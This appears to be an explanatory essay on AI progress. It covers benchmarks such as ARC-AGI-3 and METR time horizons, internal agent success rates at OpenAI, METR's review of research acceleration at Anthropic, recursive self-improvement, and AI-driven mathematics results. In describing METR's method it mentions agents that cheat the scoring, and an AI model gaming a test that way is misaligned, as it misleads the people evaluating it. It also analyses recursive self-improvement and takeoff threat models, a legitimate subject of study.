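ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that puzzled OpenAI, shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. ARC Prize released it in March 2026 as a successor to the grid puzzles on which o3 had done well. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. At least two people solved each of the 135 games without special training.

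In the spring, no leading model scored above 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises ARC Prize's study of 160 of their attempts. The models often mistook a game for a familiar one. For example, GPT-5.5 decided that a game about key combinations was the arcade classic *Breakout*. As in the car-wash mistake, the model relied on a surface similarity despite the evidence.

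The models also identified the effects of individual actions without combining them. In a painting game, Opus 4.7 found that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. In a third game, it solved the first level while wrongly assuming that a click would teleport its character. It treated its success as confirmation and got stuck on the next level.

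OpenAI attributed part of the problem to the official test software, which did not keep the reasoning behind a model's earlier moves. When OpenAI turned on two settings, one that retained this reasoning and one that condensed the record when it grew too long, GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled. In the painting game, no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. For this model at least, the earlier failure in that game was mostly due to the lost reasoning rather than an inability to understand the game.

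ARC Prize now reports scores for a standard setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and for adapters that preserve its full reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both for that model, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the latest standard scores:

| Model | Released | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
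| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard column is the fairer measure of progress because it holds the software roughly constant. The best score in that column still rose from almost nothing to about 80% in little more than half a year. The rise had intermediate stages, and anyone who watched the July results had a warning. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize credits the step to 30% to stronger logical reasoning. By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

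Weaker models still perform unevenly. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, at 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### Research work inside OpenAI

Benchmarks show uneven progress between fields. OpenAI has also measured it within a single job, that of its own researchers, who delegate a growing share of their work to coding agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) groups the delegated tasks by how long they would take a person. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

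The success rate also varied greatly by kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, give more of the breakdown:

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
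| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (the systems that run finished models) | 25% |

This ranking fits poorly with the theory that models are best where a computer can check the work. Code for serving models has tests and measurable speed, yet it comes last, while communication, which is hard to score, does much better. Python may behave the same in training as in real life, as Lee says, but a company's serving system also involves specialised hardware and years of undocumented decisions by colleagues, and training exercises probably contain little of either. The ranking may also reflect differences in the length of the tasks or in how strictly OpenAI judges success.

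OpenAI warns that the rise since March may partly reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate. For example, if 40% of the tasks were monitoring and 60% were serving code, the table's rates would give an overall success rate of 47%. If researchers reversed the proportions, it would be 57%, with no improvement in the agents. The rise could also understate the agents' improvement, because people tend to hand over harder tasks as they come to trust a tool.

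Researchers at OpenAI still think they are better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One of them, who works on pretraining, was not at all sure this would last.

### Naam's gap between benchmarks and real work

Naam uses the same OpenAI data, along with Google's, to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. At an 80% success rate, agents complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he corrects the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, or about six and nine hours.

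Part of this gap comes from the unit of measurement. METR counts how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the codebase might need as little as a tenth of the time. Naam acknowledges this but says his gaps are much larger than tenfold. But if the full factor of ten applies, a three- or fourfold gap remains. At a doubling every four months, models would close that gap in about seven or eight months.

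His stronger claim is that the real-world figure is growing much more slowly than the forecasts. Whether that is so depends heavily on the success rate one chooses. As a rough check, suppose that success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, and treat OpenAI's two groups as tasks of three and six hours. The curves through the March and October figures then give:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
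|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

So the same data support both a fast trend and a slow one. The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie far outside the range of the measured tasks, but the October value is close to Naam's.

Uneven ability would produce this pattern. Suppose agents nearly always fail at certain kinds of task, which make up a quarter of both short and long tasks. Their overall success rate then can't reach 80% at any length, however good they become at everything else. The task length at which they succeed 80% of the time stays tiny until somebody fixes the weak areas, while the length at which they succeed 50% of the time can grow quickly. Naam is therefore right that nobody should hand over hours of mixed research work and expect reliable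 results, but the slow growth at 80% is weaker evidence that the underlying abilities are improving slowly.

Naam also gives a persuasive explanation of why benchmarks make AI systems look more capable than they are. Benchmark designers favour tasks that a program can grade, because grading by hand is slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning also works best on those tasks, so benchmarks tend to test the areas where AI systems are strong.

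### How jumps add up to a smooth average

An average across many domains can rise smoothly even when each domain improves suddenly. Suppose an index averages 20 benchmarks, and each quarter a different one jumps from 10% to 90%. The index then rises by 4 points every quarter for five years, in a straight line. The same effect smooths a model's loss, which averages over many separate skills rather than whole fields.

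The jumps don't have to be evenly spaced for the index to rise steadily, as long as it includes enough benchmarks. If each benchmark jumps in a random quarter, an index of 20 benchmarks rises unevenly, with no gain in about a third of quarters. With 200 benchmarks, the average gain is still 4 points, and the gain in most quarters is between 3 and 5. Someone looking at that chart would reasonably conclude that AI improves steadily. They could forecast the index's value next year quite well, but not which 40 or so benchmarks were about to jump.

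An average can hide a large jump on one benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 scores climbed from 0.4% to 81.2% on the standard setup, which would add about 4 points to a plain average of 20 benchmarks and less than half a point to an average of 200. Real indexes use more elaborate methods, but they hide detail in a similar way. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, so it would have gained nine or ten points in the seven months from April to November. That gain would not have shown that models had gone from failing almost all of the ARC-AGI-3 games to winning most of them.

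Averaging across domains smooths out jumps only when they come at different times. An improvement that helps everywhere, such as longer chains of thought or a better memory for earlier steps, raises scores in many domains together, so the index rises faster. Epoch's index began rising faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024.

A straight line in the combined scores is also poor evidence that single abilities jump, because 200 gradual curves would produce one too. The separate scores show which is happening, and they differ from case to case. ARC-AGI-3 scores shot up, while OpenAI's success rates on research tasks roughly doubled over seven months.

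### Whether the gaps are closing

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) makes the best-known recent case that the unevenness is shrinking. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who worked on the 2023 consultants experiment, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do on a computer. He thinks Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there and that the remaining weak spots are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

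Mollick's evidence is a set of hard assignments in unrelated fields. The model turned a small keyboard with a few lights into a game console, apparently without any public instructions to work from. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to build a service for equipment salespeople. The same plan from a team of his MBA students would have impressed him, though he stopped the experiment before the model had to run the business.

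Mollick also asked the model for a teaching website based on a demanding literature course that W. H. Auden gave in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game that involved ringing bells. The model also explained the effect of a poem's rhythm without taking into account what Auden had written about it. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but identified none of them without prompting. He describes these as lapses of taste and judgement, and is not always sure whether the model or his instructions were at fault.

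Nobody can check taste automatically, so Mollick's remaining gaps roughly fit Karpathy's argument, though they are one person's impressions of tasks he chose. The ShellBench results fit it less well. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted each task in three identical runs and succeeded three times out of three on fewer than half of the tasks. That standard is demanding, since an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts would pass all three only 42% of the time if its failures were independent, but forgetting to collect a child from school is still a simple error.

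AI has nevertheless improved quickly at everyday tasks. OpenAI built a benchmark of such tasks, for which users wrote both the tasks and the rules for judging the answers. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, scored 49.3% on it, and GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later, scored 80%. Companies use such tests to train their models as well as to measure them. Once somebody has written down what makes a good meal plan or apartment search, a computer can check the answers, at least roughly. Gaps could plausibly close one after another in this way, which would favour the tasks that companies consider worth writing rules for.

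How large the remaining gaps appear also depends on which tasks benchmark designers choose. ARC Prize designs each new benchmark around things that current models do badly. It is working on ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, which will test whether models can come up with new ideas. Early scores will probably be low, and they would be low even if models had become more consistent across nearly all other tasks.

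## What the trend lines over time show

Most benchmarks become too easy for new AI models within a year or two, so no single one can show how fast AI has improved over a longer period. The time horizon estimated by the evaluation group METR and the Epoch Capabilities Index published by Epoch AI avoid this problem by combining many tests. People who disagree about whether AI progress is steady or speeding up are often arguing about one of these two measures.

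### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures tasks by how long they take people. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with written instructions and a result that a computer can check. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated the scoring.

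METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. In a simple form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and succeeds on 80% of 20-minute tasks. Then β is about 0.77, and the curve gives a 92% chance of success on five-minute tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks.

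A time horizon describes the amount of human labour an AI can replace, as Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers behind the measure, explains in a note for METR (2026). A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works alone for two hours, because agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

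### How Epoch AI puts models on one scale

Epoch AI's index combines benchmarks of very different difficulty, and few models have taken all the same ones. A plain average would therefore favour models that had taken the easy tests. Epoch AI instead uses a statistical method from educational testing, item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a mathematics index that the group built to be comparable with the main one:

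P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the recorded answers. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The same gain in ability can look large or small, depending on the test. With a set to 1:

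| Model's ability (θ) | Easy question (b = −2) | Hard question (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 95% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% |

The model seems to have stopped improving on the easy test but has improved enormously on the hard one. Its index score rises by the same two points whichever test is used. GPT-4 and the models of 2026 can therefore be plotted on one line, even though GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on many of today's tests.

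### From seven months to three and a half

METR published its first trend in March 2025. The best model then was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, re-tested many of the models and found that the doubling time depended heavily on the starting year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling about every 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. To convert a doubling time of m months into growth per year, calculate 2^(12/m):

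| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Growth of ten times a year is much faster than 3.3 times, but the November estimate is slower than METR's January estimate for models since 2024. These figures are good evidence that horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, but because METR changed the tasks between estimates, they are poor evidence that the growth rate has kept rising since then.

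A rough check gives a similar result. Going from a horizon of one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached only about seven hours.

Epoch AI also finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. These changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best other models.

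In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On the index, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line starts higher and rises two to three times as steeply. nostalgebraist saw only a change of slope in the index. The scores are consistent with both readings. The best score rose from 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 142.7 with o1 in December, a gain that would take about eleven months at the later rate, but the scores are noisy enough that a trend line without a jump could account for much of it.

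The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work, but notes that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

### Why a steady doubling can feel sudden

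An exponential trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale because each doubling has the same height. If a horizon of one hour grows tenfold every year, it reaches ten hours after one year, 100 after two and 1,000 after three, which is about half a working year. On an ordinary scale, the line looks flat and then shoots up, whatever year the chart ends, because about 90% of the total rise comes in the most recent year.

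The change is less dramatic for tasks of a fixed length. With β at 0.77, as above, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by 1.7. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a model family would take about 15 months to go from 10% to 50% on tasks that take a person a week, for example. At the old pace, it would take about 29 months. A company that tried the tool every quarter would see gradual improvement, while one that came back after two years would see a jump. Someone interested in only one task might also see a jump, since GPT-5's results suggest that a model often goes from always failing a particular task to always passing it.

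Forecasters who know the trend well can still be surprised. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast Ajeya Cotra made when the best measured horizon was about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for faster recent growth. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with a horizon of about 12 hours, already half of Cotra's guess. The forecast looked much too low in spring, but METR's November figure of 27 hours is fairly close to it. The comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks by then.

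### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence of a second acceleration comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models and records of training computation, and interviewed about 15 staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main results. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, its models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period already includes the first reasoning models.

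Based on all the evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the extra speed comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, according to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). On that estimate, if Anthropic is now improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast without AI help.

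The timing partly supports this. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. However, early in 2026 Claude was doing almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish. By August it was doing about a quarter, under human supervision. METR was told that AI mostly helps human researchers, and it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

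Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing it "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". This is a reasonable worry, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

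The philosopher Toby Ord reads the remaining evidence differently. One of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. thezvi concedes that the public models alone fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no change in the trend, but argues that the unreleased models don't. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. Future models should help settle the matter, because if Ord is right, their scores should rise at close to the old rate from the level Mythos reached.

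In its report, published in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR gives several reasons its estimate could be wrong. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is. The index also concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. In the other direction, some growth rates seem to have risen very recently, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

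The difference between 1.4 and 2 matters to Anthropic in particular because the company had set a warning threshold at two years of progress in one. Its August risk report put the acceleration below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

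### How AI research on AI could turn gradual gains into abrupt ones

If AI systems speed up AI research, each new system arrives sooner and speeds up research more than the last. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for the end point of this process, when an AI system can design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet and is "not inevitable".

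A simple model shows how the feedback could produce something close to a jump. Suppose capability doubles in the first 12 months, and each further doubling takes a fraction q of the time the previous one took. If q is 1, progress is a steady exponential. If q is 0.8, the second doubling takes 9.6 months and the third 7.7. The first seven doublings take almost four years and the next seven take ten months. All later doublings, however many there are, would fit into less than three months. Progress is continuous throughout, and each AI model is only somewhat better than the last, but nearly all of the gain comes at the end. A real process would reach some limit long before that, and the dispute is mostly about which limit and when.

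If q is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows down, despite the help from AI. This could happen because good ideas become harder to find, or because research also needs computers to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the second effect with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They used a standard formula from economics in which research output Y depends on labour L (human or AI) and computation K:

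Y = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

I set both weights to one half to keep the example simple. ρ measures how easily labour can replace computation. If ρ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour with no extra computation raises output about 30 times. If ρ is −1, the same increase raises output only 1.98 times, and no amount of labour could do more than double it. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from their two versions of the model. In one, labour could easily replace computation, and in the other, which accounted for the growing size of the largest models, it could not. The data don't settle whether the feedback would die out.

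Whitfill has since worked on a longer paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, with METR's Tom Cunningham and seven other economists. In a July 2026 note, Whitfill and Cunningham say they want to know whether to expect capabilities to accelerate, and that the paper uses a series of simple models to study how AI could cause this (METR, 2026).

Researchers' stated preferences also provide some evidence. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computation. Asked separately about staff, they said they would give up 40% of the team. Researchers who thought computation was the only real limit would not give up so much of it, though these trades were hypothetical. At Anthropic, METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this because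 its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

Forecasts of when AI will largely take over its own development vary. In February 2026, a simple model by Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. After METR's Anthropic study, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

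Long before any of these measurements existed, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how abrupt such a process would be. Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, although a four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year. He reasoned that before anybody builds an extremely useful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is still very useful, and companies will rush to exploit it. Yudkowsky expected a few advances to matter far more than the rest. He argued that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet that difference was enough for people to build cities and rockets. Christiano answered that evolution had not been trying to produce engineers, while AI companies are trying to produce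 useful systems at every step.

METR's account of Anthropic fits Christiano's picture better so far, because AI became a helpful research assistant well before it could do much research alone. But in 2021, Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, and Gemini won one. That result favours Yudkowsky only by a factor of about two, and predicting fast progress is different from predicting abrupt progress.

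### Tidy tasks and a small group of testers

The most common criticism of METR's chart is that the tasks are not much like real work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived, citing METR's own list of differences. A computer scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few penalise mistakes or limit resources. METR accepts most of this. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that about half of the code changes that passed the tests of one popular programming benchmark would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Naam's estimates of task length for real work at Google and OpenAI are also far shorter than METR's figures suggest.

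These findings are good reasons not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do 27 hours of somebody's job. They cast less doubt on the trend, unless progress on messy work is also slower. METR has started to test this. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but such tests don't go back far enough to show a trend.

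Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, since as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

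An error that multiplies all the times by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. Suppose METR's estimates are right for one-hour tasks, but its long tasks take people half as long as it thinks. The growth since March 2025 would then be from one hour to 13.5 hours, and the doubling time over those 20 months would be 5.3 months rather than 4.2. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers.

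### Wide margins and the 50% mark

METR's confidence intervals are wide for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. For Opus 4.6, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks near that length, and it ran short. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which is one reason the November update needed new tasks.

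Small choices in the analysis matter more when there are few hard tasks. A correction to METR's curve-fitting in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less (METR (2026)). *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves that match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the original data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and because there was no sign of a slowdown. Those are sound reasons to use it to forecast the next few months, but weaker ones for forecasting the next few years.

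Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, questions both the use of human time to measure difficulty and the choice of a 50% success rate (Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*). People who delegate work usually want it done right more than half the time. METR replies that the trend at 80% is very similar, though Witkin points out that the 80% horizons are much shorter. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. On the example curve with a two-hour horizon, the 99% point comes at about 19 seconds. Nobody could time people reliably on tasks that short, and a single faulty task would distort the result. The 50% mark is the easiest to measure, and it is useful for work where checking an answer takes much less effort than producing it.

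His objection to human time is stronger for some tasks than others. A computer can almost instantly add up ten thousand numbers, which would take a person hours. METR tries to avoid such cases by using tasks that can't be split into independent pieces, so it would count a thousand one-hour problems as one-hour tasks. Even so, two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, as GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on tasks of similar length show.

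### Whether the scale means anything

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection to both charts. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nothing guarantees that one point on an AI index always represents the same amount of improvement. Scores may rank models without measuring the gaps between them. If so, "twice as fast" has no clear meaning, because the ratio would change with the scale. A time horizon that doubles every seven months is a straight line if we plot its logarithm and a steepening curve if we plot hours, and no fact about AI makes either plot the correct one.

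The choice of scale is a serious problem for claims about gradual acceleration, because stretching the scale a little more at the top can create or remove the acceleration. It is a smaller problem for claims about a sharp break. Model scores just before and just after the break are almost the same, so any smooth stretching multiplies both slopes by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. If the index really became 90% steeper at one moment in April 2024, it did so on every smooth version of the scale.

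That argument fails if test scores began to reflect something different at about the same time. Companies began to use reinforcement learning heavily in 2024, mainly on tasks with checkable answers. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, and Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same limitation, because the index behind it covers the same kind of task.

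## Mathematics from 2025 to 2026: a field that changed quickly

AI has improved fastest on tasks with checkable answers, which are common in mathematics. In mid-2025, the best AI systems could match the strongest high school students in contests. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. No recent example better supports the view that AI reasoning can arrive suddenly.

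### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Their models solved five of the six problems, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*. These problems are hard, but the organisers already know the solutions, and a very good student can solve one in an hour or two.

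Epoch AI's FrontierMath is much harder. Professional mathematicians write its problems, and a computer can check the answers. When Epoch AI added Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (ASCII, *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*). It also solved the one problem in the tier that no AI had solved before (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*). Epoch AI revised the tier in between, so the two scores come from slightly different tests, but the revision can't explain a gain of more than 90 points.

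AI tools were next applied to open problems, starting with small ones. A website tracks the more than a thousand unproved statements left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reported in February that AI tools had helped with around 100 of them. At first, the tools mostly searched the literature for existing solutions to similar problems, but in at least two cases ChatGPT produced an original and valid proof.

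In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem almost 90 years old. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results by an early version of Astra, all on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade.

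Three results from the autumn are the most famous:

- In September, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smoothly flowing fluid can stop flowing smoothly under the standard equations. This took 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).
- On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, including the first proof that a whole strip of the region where the Riemann hypothesis might fail contains no exceptions.
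- On 20 November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, which says exactly where certain zeros of a function lie and so how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

The last two results are closely related. The zeros all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis puts them on the centre line, at ½. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver that got thinner higher up the strip. OpenAI's model ruled out zeros to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). This means the usual estimate of how many primes lie below x is off by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, that is about 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² under the full hypothesis.

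### Counting the solved problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) starts from a list of problems, ranked by how often papers mention them, because a list of successes can make any field look as if it is accelerating. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent annualized rate is about 16 times the record.

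Ranking by mentions favours old problems with well-known names and largely misses questions that are central to their field but have no standard name. Related problems can also be solved together, which makes the count larger than the number of separate breakthroughs. OpenAI's October proof about the Riemann strip, for example, also settled a separate question about Siegel zeros. If the ranking includes papers from 2026, the publicity around a solved problem will have pushed it up the list. None of these effects looks large enough to matter much here, since the rate would still be eight times the old record even if half of the 32 were removed.

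The best-known alternative is ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by repeatedly asking language models which of two is more important. OpenAI's October release covers 90 of the 500. Because AI systems chose the list, it is a weaker measure of importance than one based on what mathematicians write about, though it is less likely to favor famous names.

djbinder found no support in the wider record for the common view that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, a task that requires more searching than understanding. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, for example, said that the Jacobian counterexample did not change his view of what AI can do, because there are a lot of polynomials and machines are good at checking them. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. In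 the October release, they account for 78 of the 372.

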